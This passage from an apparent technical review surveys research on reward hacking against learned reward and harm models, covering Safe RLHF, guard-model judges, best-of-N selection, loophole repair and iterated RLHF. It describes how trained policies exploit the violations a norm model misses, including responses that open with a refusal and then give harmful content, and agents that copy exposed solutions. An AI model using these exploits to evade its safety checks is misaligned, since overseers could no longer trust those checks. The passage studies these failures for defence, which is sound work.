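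The accuracy task's reward model is the closest of the three to a norm model, since it judges whether a summary contradicts its source. Ensembles helped least on this task. A summary without numbers may be accurate, so approving it isn't necessarily missing a violation. The policy lowered its risk of a violation by telling the reader less, and more accurate judgements of factual consistency would not have prevented this.

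A result by Afrin and Shihab (2026) connects shared errors with the size of the search. Let $v$ be the variance of the ensemble's average error, which shared errors keep high however many models there are. If large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, the average amount by which the ensemble overrates its favourite among $K$ candidates is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

apart from any error that is the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. With 64 candidates, the limit is then 2.23 for five models and 2.05 for a hundred. Five models with independent errors would bring it down to 1.29. The limit also applies when a search reacts to earlier scores, but only if large errors remain as rare given everything the search has already learned. Reinforcement learning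 may well break that condition, because it deliberately moves towards responses that have scored highly.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that give one network several scoring heads, attach several small sets of extra parameters to it, or average the parameters of several reward models. In a comparison it cites, the extra parameters were more effective against reward hacking than separate heads. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that models built on one pretrained network tend to share its errors.

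*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method closer to the conservative critics used for robots. The method samples several responses, uses the reward model to select among them, and trains the reward model to score the resulting policy low while still fitting the human preferences. This can remove high scores that the data do not support. It would not remove a preference for long summaries if the human judges shared that preference. Retraining on fresh labels, the subject of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), at least adds information about the policy's current behavior.

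### Does cautious initial training make exploitation worse?

Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that it deteriorates in a similar way at high KL divergence. DPO has a caution setting that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. A model trained more cautiously might exploit a reward model less in later training.

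Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three caution settings, then trained each version against an ensemble of three reward models. The true score was each version's accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured the damage as the cumulative gap between the ensemble's score and the true score.

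| Caution setting | Cumulative gap | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper treats this perfect ranking as statistically significant, but three results have only six possible orders, so this one would arise by chance one time in six. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. The setting also multiplied the KL penalty in the second phase of training. A stronger penalty should reduce exploitation, so it may not explain the result, but the experiment can't separate the penalty's effect from the setting's other effect.

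The measure itself is a bigger problem. At each step $t$ the gap is

$$G(t) = \frac{\text{ensemble score at } t}{|\text{ensemble score at the start}|} - \frac{\text{accuracy at } t}{|\text{accuracy at the start}|}$$

and the cumulative figure counts only the steps where $G$ is positive. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding a constant to all its scores changes none of its preferences. Dividing by the starting score therefore gives an arbitrary result, which can be enormous if that score happens to be near zero.

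The gap was negative most of the time, and for the least cautious model it reached about −3,000,000. Sahoo and colleagues interpret negative values as a sign that the ensemble overestimates performance, but their own definition implies the opposite. The extreme value may result from the roughly 0.0000001 they add to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the model got no problems right at the first check and 36% right later, the formula would give a gap of about −3,000,000, although the model had improved.

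Their proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. They argue that caution makes a model's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, where the ensemble is easier to exploit. But variety before the second phase was nearly the same at all three caution settings, and the most cautious model's responses were the closest to the training data. Only the ensemble's disagreement changed as the argument requires. The proof in the appendix is meant to show that caution reduces variety, but it shows that caution increases it.

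Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three settings and one family of models are too few to generalize from. They recommend a setting of about 1.08, which they took from a curve with three adjustable parameters fitted to three points. A convincing test would keep the later KL penalty fixed, repeat each setting several times and report the change in accuracy directly. Even a positive result would be about models that stay close to their starting point, not norm estimates that err toward "violation".

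## Language models trained against a learned harm model

The overoptimization experiments gave a language model one learned score to maximize. Developers who want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless often use two, a task reward for helpful answers and a norm model that detects harmful ones. No simulator exists to determine which answers are harmful, so many published results use another model to judge them. Some use the same norm model that guided the training, so they don't count the violations it misses.

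### Safe RLHF

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses overall. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked about helpfulness and harm separately. The two can conflict when, for example, somebody asks how to become a serial killer, since a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harm. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

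The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, which supplies the task reward. The harm judgements train a cost model $C$. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term teaches the model to rank the pair. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label, and one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Rankings alone would not tell the model where harm begins.

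Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead and let the multiplier λ rise and fall with it. Low costs can then offset high ones. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, so the policy meets the limit even though the cost model correctly flagged the last response.

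The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and ran three rounds of training. Each round began with new labels for the current chatbot's responses and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded. The first cost model classified 95.6% of its test responses correctly, and the later two about 85%, although the test data changed between rounds. The paper does not report missed violations and false alarms separately.

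Three kinds of judge assessed the results:

- **A cost model** trained on the labels from all three rounds placed about half of Alpaca-7B's responses on the harmful side of zero, but only a minority of the final chatbot's. This model had learned from the same labels as the cost models used in training, so it could share their blind spots.
- **GPT-4**, which had no part in the training, compared pairs of responses. The final chatbot's harmlessness rating was 268 points above Alpaca-7B's on the Elo scale used in chess, and its helpfulness rating was 245 points above.
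- **People** making the same comparisons put the gains at 238 and 364 points. They also flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of the final chatbot's.

The last result is the most informative because it limits how many violations the cost model could have missed. People judged only 2.45% of responses harmful, so by their standard and on these prompts, the model missed no more than that. But the judges were crowdworkers, like those who labelled the training data, so any kind of harm that crowdworkers overlook would be missing from both the training labels and the 2.45%.

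### The keyword criticism

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. The paper gives three examples of responses that people considered safe. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, the model gave 0.80 to a response that said nobody can pick a lock without a lockpick and advised calling a locksmith, 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical, and 0.60 to an explanation of how forensic laboratories detect poison.

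These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the cost model flagged nearly everything in the researchers' tests, including 422 of the 466 safe responses in a labelled sample of 1,000. It would therefore flag many harmless answers whether or not they contained alarming words. A better test would change the words but keep the meaning. The sample also implies an accuracy of 58%, far below the roughly 85% that Dai and colleagues measured, perhaps because the two groups used different test data or thresholds.

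Pandit and colleagues also claim that harmful answers can pass if they avoid the flagged words. In this sample, though, the old cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses. Its only errors were false alarms, which make a chatbot less helpful but do not teach it to break norms.

They also offer a mathematical explanation for the false alarms. Suppose one safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators rank a second safe response as slightly more harmful. The ranking pushes the second cost up and the safe label pushes it down. They assume that among $K$ responses the ranking counts $K(K-1)/2$ times and the label only $K$ times, so the second cost becomes positive once $K$ reaches about five. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published averages both terms over the same pairs, which gives them equal weight however many responses there are. The second cost then settles at −0.45, which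 still counts as safe.

### The replacement and its results

The new cost model is a version of Meta's language model Llama 2 that predicts the probability that a response is unsafe. It learns from 2,500 labelled responses rather than from comparisons between pairs, and many of these responses contain alarming words in a harmless context. A response counts as unsafe if it could help somebody do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose. When Pandit and colleagues trained this design on the older method's data and tested it on the same 1,000 responses, it raised only 22 false alarms but missed 8 violations.

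They also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\{0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\}$$

To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained four chatbots and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. People and WildGuard, a guard model not used in the training, judged the responses.

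| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, judged by people | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe and helpful, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Adjustable | 57.0% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| Old | Fixed | 67.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Adjustable | 71.0% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Fixed | 91.5% | 93.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, and the two judges agree closely. The gap between the chatbots looks larger when the new cost model is the judge. On 120 other adversarial prompts, it accepted 106 responses from the chatbot trained against it and only 22 from the Safe RLHF chatbot. The prompts differ, but one would expect a larger gap when a method is scored by its own norm model.

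Another test measures missed violations almost directly. The new cost model accepted 898 of 1,000 responses from the chatbot trained against it, and a human expert judged 56 of those unsafe. It also accepted 786 responses from the Safe RLHF chatbot, of which 72 were unsafe. The chatbot trained against this cost model therefore produced fewer missed violations than the other, so the test shows no sign of exploitation. However, the two chatbots also differ in other ways, so comparing the same chatbot before and after training would give better evidence.

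### What "certifiable" covers

The name refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, and λ is at least $R/\epsilon$, then the best policy under the penalty has an average cost of at most $d + \epsilon$. The proof assumes that some policy within the limit earns a reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, λ has to be twice as large. The experiments used a λ of 20. With that value and rewards between 0 and 5, the average predicted probability of harm could exceed the limit by up to 0.25.

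The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find, and it limits only an average. In training, the penalty is zero whenever a batch's average score is within the limit. At a limit of 0.5, a batch with nine responses scored 0.05 and one scored 0.95 gets no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold for each response, although they criticize Safe RLHF for the same weakness.

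Even a guarantee for each response would be a guarantee about the cost model's output. Let $v$ be 1 for a true violation and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat c$ be the predicted probability. For any policy,

$$\text{true violation rate} = \mathbb{E}[\hat c] + \mathbb{E}[v - \hat c]$$

The theorem limits the first term, but no choice of λ limits the second, which is the cost model's average underestimate on the trained policy's responses. A policy that produced only violations like plan C, each with a predicted probability of 0.03, would have an average cost of 0.03 and a violation rate of 100%.

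By contrast, Shmueli and Shperberg include the cost model's error in the safety margin of their theorem about learned simulators. In their example, the cost model predicts zero cost for an unsafe action. This error enlarges the margin, so the policy correctly fails to meet it. However, calculating the margin requires measuring the true costs.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

An average cost measured during training can be too low by luck, particularly after an agent has searched for a policy that makes it low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting some prompts aside. They train a chatbot on the rest under a deliberately strict constraint:

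$$\text{mean}(C) + K\,\text{sd}(C) \;\le\; \tau$$

Here τ is the limit, and $K$ depends on the batch size, the number of prompts set aside and the chosen error level δ. The finished chatbot then answers the $m$ prompts it has not seen, and the developer accepts it only if

$$\text{mean}(C) + \frac{\text{sd}(C)}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1} \;\le\; \tau$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the chatbot fails, the method returns no model. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, τ is 0 and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 prompts set aside, the average cost has to be below about −0.1 to pass. With batches of 64, the training constraint demands an average below about −3.4, so a chatbot that meets it should pass easily.

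Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a chatbot whose expected cost is above τ is at most δ. The proof assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts, and that users' prompts resemble those in the test. The guarantee holds regardless of how the search found the policy, as with calibration on a solver's own choices.

In 30 trials with a small model and δ at 0.1, the method never returned a chatbot with an expected cost above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 successes would be about 4%. But every chatbot passed the held-out test, so the trials include no example of the test rejecting a bad one. In single trials with stricter limits of −9 and −12, the new method met both limits and Safe RLHF exceeded both.

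All of these scores came from the cost model. The independent comparison used GPT-4 and 100 prompts the chatbots had not seen. GPT-4 rated the new method's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 15. The comparison also doesn't show how many responses were harmful, because the less harmful of two responses may still be a violation.

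The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, so it has the same gap as the fixed-penalty theorem. If the chatbot finds a kind of violation that the cost model scores at −5, those responses lower the average and help it pass. More test prompts would only tighten the bound on that average, which is the wrong quantity. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. RAD makes it harder for low scores to offset high ones, but a violation that the cost model misses still gets a low score.

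The limit itself is also a problem. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the two label terms that Dai and colleagues had added to the loss. A model trained that way has no natural zero, so whether a chatbot passes can depend on an arbitrary constant, and a response with a cost below zero is not necessarily harmless. The same test would avoid both problems if people supplied true labels for a random sample of the chatbot's responses.

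### Counting missed violations during training

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chatbots, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability that a response helps cause harm. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. Comparing a chatbot before and after training requires judges whose scores never enter the reward, so the researchers had the guard model Qwen3Guard and the language model gpt-oss-120b score the responses separately.

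Before training, Lee and colleagues compared Jev's ratings with human labels. Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as harmless and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Another guard model, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the same 30. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

They then compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. The table shows the change in missed violations as a share of all responses to harmful prompts, counting only violations that the reward judge passed with high confidence.

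| Reward | Independent judge | Change in missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Qwen3Guard | Fell in all 11 runs, significantly in 7 (from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main run) |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | Qwen3Guard | Rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points |
| WildGuard's probability | Qwen3Guard | No clear change in either run |
| WildGuard's probability | gpt-oss | Rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%) |

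When Jev's probability was the reward, the violations that Jev missed usually became a larger share of the remaining harm, because the harm it detected fell faster. The number of missed violations also fell, so the chatbots were not replacing detected violations with missed ones.

Using the same judge's verdict as a yes-or-no reward reversed the trend. A response with a 45% predicted chance of harm then earns as much as one with 1%, so the chatbot has no incentive to move further from the boundary. This may explain the increase, although Lee and colleagues do not establish the cause. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. A standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in these runs.

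In the WildGuard runs, most of the additional responses that gpt-oss flagged opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe. A developer who relied on Qwen3Guard alone would have seen no rise in unsafe responses.

Independent models can also overstate how many violations a judge misses. Two people reviewed 200 late responses from two runs trained on Jev's probability. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, the reviewers' final labels marked only 13.3% as harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that their reference judges overstated missed violations seven- to ninefold. However, the two reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Across the whole review, they eventually judged ten confidently passed responses harmful, and the newer models gpt-5.6-sol and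 claude-opus-5.5 caught only one of these. Nobody reviewed the runs with rising numbers in this way, so only models' judgements support those increases.

This experiment also put little task pressure on the chatbots to commit violations that the harm model would miss. Some runs rewarded helpfulness, but only on harmless prompts, so no chatbot was rewarded for giving a useful answer to a harmful request.

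### Adding a reward for helpfulness

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) applied that pressure by selecting among a chatbot's responses instead of training it. The chatbot wrote up to 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard 3 removed those it classified as unsafe, and a reward model selected the one it scored as most helpful from the rest. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then judged the selected response. The norm model, Llama Guard 3, stayed the same throughout, so only the amount of search for task reward changed.

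With the helpfulness model that Dai and colleagues released, the share of chosen responses that were violations the filter had missed rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Picking at random among the accepted responses did not produce this rise. As the number of candidates grew, the risk that no safe candidate would pass the filter fell, but the chance that a violation would outscore every safe candidate increased, reaching 11.7% at 256. The pattern was similar but weaker with another filter.

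A theorem in the same paper shows that choosing from more candidates can make a violation almost certain. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's responses are violations that the filter accepts and the reward model scores above every safe response. The chance of choosing one is then about 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. This can happen even when the average error is tiny, as with the extrapolation errors described earlier.

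Limiting the chi-squared divergence of the chosen responses from the accepted ones caps the share that are violations, however many candidates there are. If 5% of accepted responses are violations and the divergence is 1, at most 27% of chosen responses can be violations. But the limit does not remove violations that passed the filter, and a selection method based on it was not always safer than choosing the highest-scoring response.

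Changing the reward model made a larger difference. Switching to Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, while keeping the same candidates and filter reduced missed violations to 6.8% at 256 candidates. Part of the reason may be that Safe RLHF's crowdworkers judged helpfulness separately from harm, so its reward model can give a high score to a detailed answer to a dangerous question. A reward model trained on overall preferences may already score such an answer lower, so harmful answers that the filter misses would earn less reward.

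## Experiments that repair loopholes while training continues

In most of the experiments so far, the norm model stayed fixed while the agent searched for mistakes in it. A developer who notices an exploit can instead correct the norm model and continue training, as Dai and colleagues did between the three rounds of Safe RLHF. The correction may stop the violations, or the agent may switch to another violation that the norm model still accepts.

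### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that fixing one loophole usually shifts the problem to another. The main example in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, is an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers notice that it plans to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. It then plans to give them cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts looking for a new drug that isn't prohibited.

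In general, when people reject the highest-scoring plan $X$, adding a penalty removes only $X$ and any other plans the penalty's wording covers. The features that made $X$ score highly still raise a plan's score, so the next-best plan is likely to share them and to differ from $X$ just enough to escape the penalty.

This requires an agent that searches for high-scoring plans, an objective that does not fully capture what people want, and too many options for anyone to check. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and verify that no other square is equivalent to it. Few real tasks allow such a check, so Arbital recommends restricting an AI to kinds of plan that people have approved instead of blocking bad ones. Developers do use a similar design to the one Arbital warns against, in which a learned penalty is subtracted from a task reward, although a commenter on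 Arbital argues that nobody sensible would build a system out of a goal and ad hoc penalties because it would fail for many other reasons.

Unlike correcting a written penalty, retraining a learned norm model on a single exploit also changes its scores for similar behaviour, so one correction may close many loopholes.

### SocioHack: a new rule after each exploit

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested the argument with written rules. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those 20 set in invented worlds.

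A language model with 30 billion parameters reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second, frozen model works out which actions the plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. A plan that breaks a rule gets no reward, and one that beats the best score so far gets a bonus. The instructions never mention loopholes. After each round, the system turns every successful exploit into a new rule and adds it to the prompt.

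A language-model judge then checked how many of the real or planted loopholes the plans had used:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted, in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no new rules | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| New rules, no training | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| New rules and training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

With the same procedure for adding rules, training raised the share of recovered historical amendments from 42.81% to 61.25%. But repeated sampling from the untrained model recovered 53.75%. The model's earlier training data may have included some of these loopholes, which are publicly documented. In the invented worlds, where that data would help less, training did worse than repeated sampling.

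Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Higher factors delayed the first exploit but barely reduced the share of amendments recovered. As with plan C, a larger penalty makes no difference to a plan that never triggers it. KL limits also had little effect. In three of the rule systems, the policy recovered an average of 70% of the amendments without a limit and 67% to 73% with limits of different strengths. Making the model's sampling much less varied had the largest effect, lowering the figure to 57%.

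These percentages measure how many different loopholes the policy found, not how much it gained from them. In five longer runs of 100 rounds each, the policy kept finding new loopholes throughout, between 12 and 65 per system, but three of the runs reached their highest score within the first 13 rounds. By the last round, the pass rate was 17% in one system and zero in the other four. If "passing" means complying with all the accumulated rules, these rules had blocked nearly everything the policy wrote, perhaps including some legitimate plans.

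SocioHack has no learned norm model, so it cannot show how far retraining one would generalize. A language model also simulates the consequences and judges the matches. The judge agreed with people's final labels on 93 of 100 pairs, and people accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's readings of plans. Neither check shows that the simulated consequences are realistic. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

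### Retraining a robot's success classifier

Robotics researchers had already met a similar problem with classifiers that judge whether a robot has finished its task. A state that the classifier wrongly accepts as a success corresponds to a missed violation. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of training such a classifier from examples of success. The first trained it once, using states from random movements as failures. The second, VICE, retrained it every round, using the states the robot had just visited as failures. The table gives the robot's average final distance from the goal over five runs.

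| Simulated task | Trained once | Retrained (VICE) | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged walking | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

In the walking task the goal was 3 metres away, so the robot with the fixed classifier made hardly any progress. VICE even beat the true signal in two tasks. Fu and colleagues think this is because the true signal is zero until the robot reaches the goal, while the classifier's score gives the robot some guidance on the way.

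Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, added human labels and used a real robot arm. They supplied 80 examples of success per task. During training, the robot periodically sent a person an image to label as success or failure, 25 to 75 times in all. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Human labels only | VICE and human labels |
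|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

So few labels were enough partly because the robot requested each one for the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. This worked better than choosing the most uncertain state. Only a state that the classifier accepts can be a false success, and those are the states the robot is trained to reach. The same rule would obtain a label for plan C even if every model in an ensemble classified it as acceptable.

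Conditions here were favourable because each task had a narrow goal that a person could recognise in one image. VICE also treats anything unlike the supplied examples as a failure, which is close to Arbital's advice to approve good plans instead of blocking bad ones.

### Several rounds of reward-model training

Developers of language models call the equivalent procedure *iterated RLHF*. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better of each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these choices and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

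In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed. However, the gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth under every setting.

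Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though part of that advantage may come from having four times as much data. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so newer data helped even when the amount stayed the same. However, the first-round model was a weak baseline, since 1,000 comparisons are fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found necessary.

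### Searching for exploits in advance

Iterated RLHF collects labels after a policy has begun to exploit the reward model, while adversarial training searches for exploits before that happens. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to find a reward model's weaknesses, so that users could review the failures and add them to the model's training data. It warned that this might take more data than developers can afford to collect.

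Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a version that needs no human labels. They trained an attacking policy to maximize

$$R_1(y) - w\,R_2(y)$$

where $R_1$ is the score of the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score of another reward model and $w$ is between 8 and 12. The attacker gets this reward only if $R_1$ rates the response above an average one, so it looks for responses that the first model accepts and the second scores very low. Against three leading reward models, human judges confirmed the mistake in 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks they examined.

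To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 successful attacks to its training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack stopped working. Chatbots trained against repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their peak quality rose only slightly. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

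The attack's failure is limited evidence, because the attacker looks only for responses that the two reward models score differently. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses errors that all the models share. Adversarial training also has diminishing returns. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and a language-model judge preferred their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference.

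### How far each repair reaches

Suppose a norm model misses 1,000 kinds of profitable violation. If each repair closes only the one the agent has found, the developer needs 1,000 repairs. If each repair closes a tenth of those that remain, fewer than one is left after 66 repairs. If each repair closes half, fewer than one is left after ten.

An agent may never find most loopholes. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. If a policy writes 10,000 responses between repairs, a violation that occurs in one response in a thousand will appear about ten times, while one that occurs in one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The nearest unblocked strategy is therefore likely to be one that the policy already produces fairly often. Repairing the common exploits may be enough until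 longer training or a wider search finds the rare ones.

Some loopholes can be repaired exactly. In one early run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents exploited exposed solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at one set of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified, so agents could no longer copy those solutions. Violations of a norm against deception can't be repaired this way, because there is no equivalent file to delete. Many of the rules added in SocioHack addressed the visible source of points but left the underlying mechanism intact, so later plans used the same mechanism in more compliant language.

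Skill at finding exploits can generalize too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy trained to exploit coding rewards also became more sycophantic, although sycophancy was not rewarded. An auditing model trained to detect exploits in one area also helped suppress them in others. In SocioHack, training on the real regulations made the policy better at finding planted loopholes it had never seen. The best version beat policies trained directly on those cases by more than 15 percentage points.

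A repair can also reach too far and spoil judgements that were right. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting chatbots worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, limit this damage by keeping the original reward function and learning a correction $g$:

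$$\hat r_{t+1} = \hat r_{\text{original}} + g_t$$

In each round, people compare the current agent's behaviour with a reference policy's. When they prefer the reference policy's behaviour but the reward function scores the agent's higher, training could correct the ranking by raising the reference policy's score or lowering the agent's. The method favours lowering the agent's score, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high somewhere. It also discourages changes where the original ranking was already right. With simulated preferences, it equalled or beat every alternative on a set of tasks known for reward hacking, and it needed far fewer comparisons.

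### Whether the new labels are true

Retraining a classifier on wrong labels adds errors. VICE labels every visited state as a failure, including real successes once the robot has learned the task. The classifier can still work because it is also trained on the supplied examples of success. If a successful state is equally common among the examples and the robot's attempts, its score settles near 0.5, while the score of a state found only among the attempts falls towards zero. But the score of a success unlike any of the examples also falls towards zero, and the human labels in the later experiment help to correct such mistakes.

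Automatic searches for exploits can mislabel good behaviour too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model looked for wrong program changes that passed a task's tests. When the model could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 supposed exploits were that solution. A developer who used those 28 as examples of cheating would teach a checker to reject correct work.

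Those mistakes are false alarms, which a developer may notice, but a label that approves a real violation strengthens the loophole without warning. The iterated RLHF experiment could not test this danger because it defined the gold model's choices as correct. But human judges who overlook a kind of harm in the first round will probably overlook it in the fourth.

### How much the policy changes between rounds

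New labels cover outputs from the policy that produced them, and optimizing against the repaired reward model then changes that policy. In each of the four rounds of iterated RLHF, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's again at high KL divergence, once the policy was producing outputs unlike those in the latest data. The scores diverged fastest in the first round.

The starting point of each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety, which leaves later training with few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the original model was the most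 reliable, although it discards whatever the previous policy had gained.

Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining may never settle. Under certain conditions, it converges on a stable reward model, which another round would leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's behaviour. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. For example, if two plans score 4.5 and 4.4, raising the second score by 0.2 can switch the agent entirely from the first plan to the second.

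More frequent repairs give the policy less time to change between them. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model to the current output of a video generator. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews its reward system after a fixed number of policy updates and compares possible repairs before adopting one. Dynamic constraint learning refits its model at every step. A norm model repaired this often would need new violation labels just as often.

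Even a stable norm model can be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking. Retraining the norm model would then change nothing, because the labels would match its predictions, and the agent would keep committing violations that the labellers do not recognise.

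## Reports from deployed AI systems

Companies also train commercial chatbots on several reward signals at once. When one of these products misbehaves, outsiders can see what it wrote or did, but developers rarely publish the reward signals, how they were weighted, or the scores that particular outputs received in training.

### What outsiders cannot see

When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, its norm model may have missed the violation, the penalty may have been too low, or the chatbot may have misread the instruction. The advice looks the same in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

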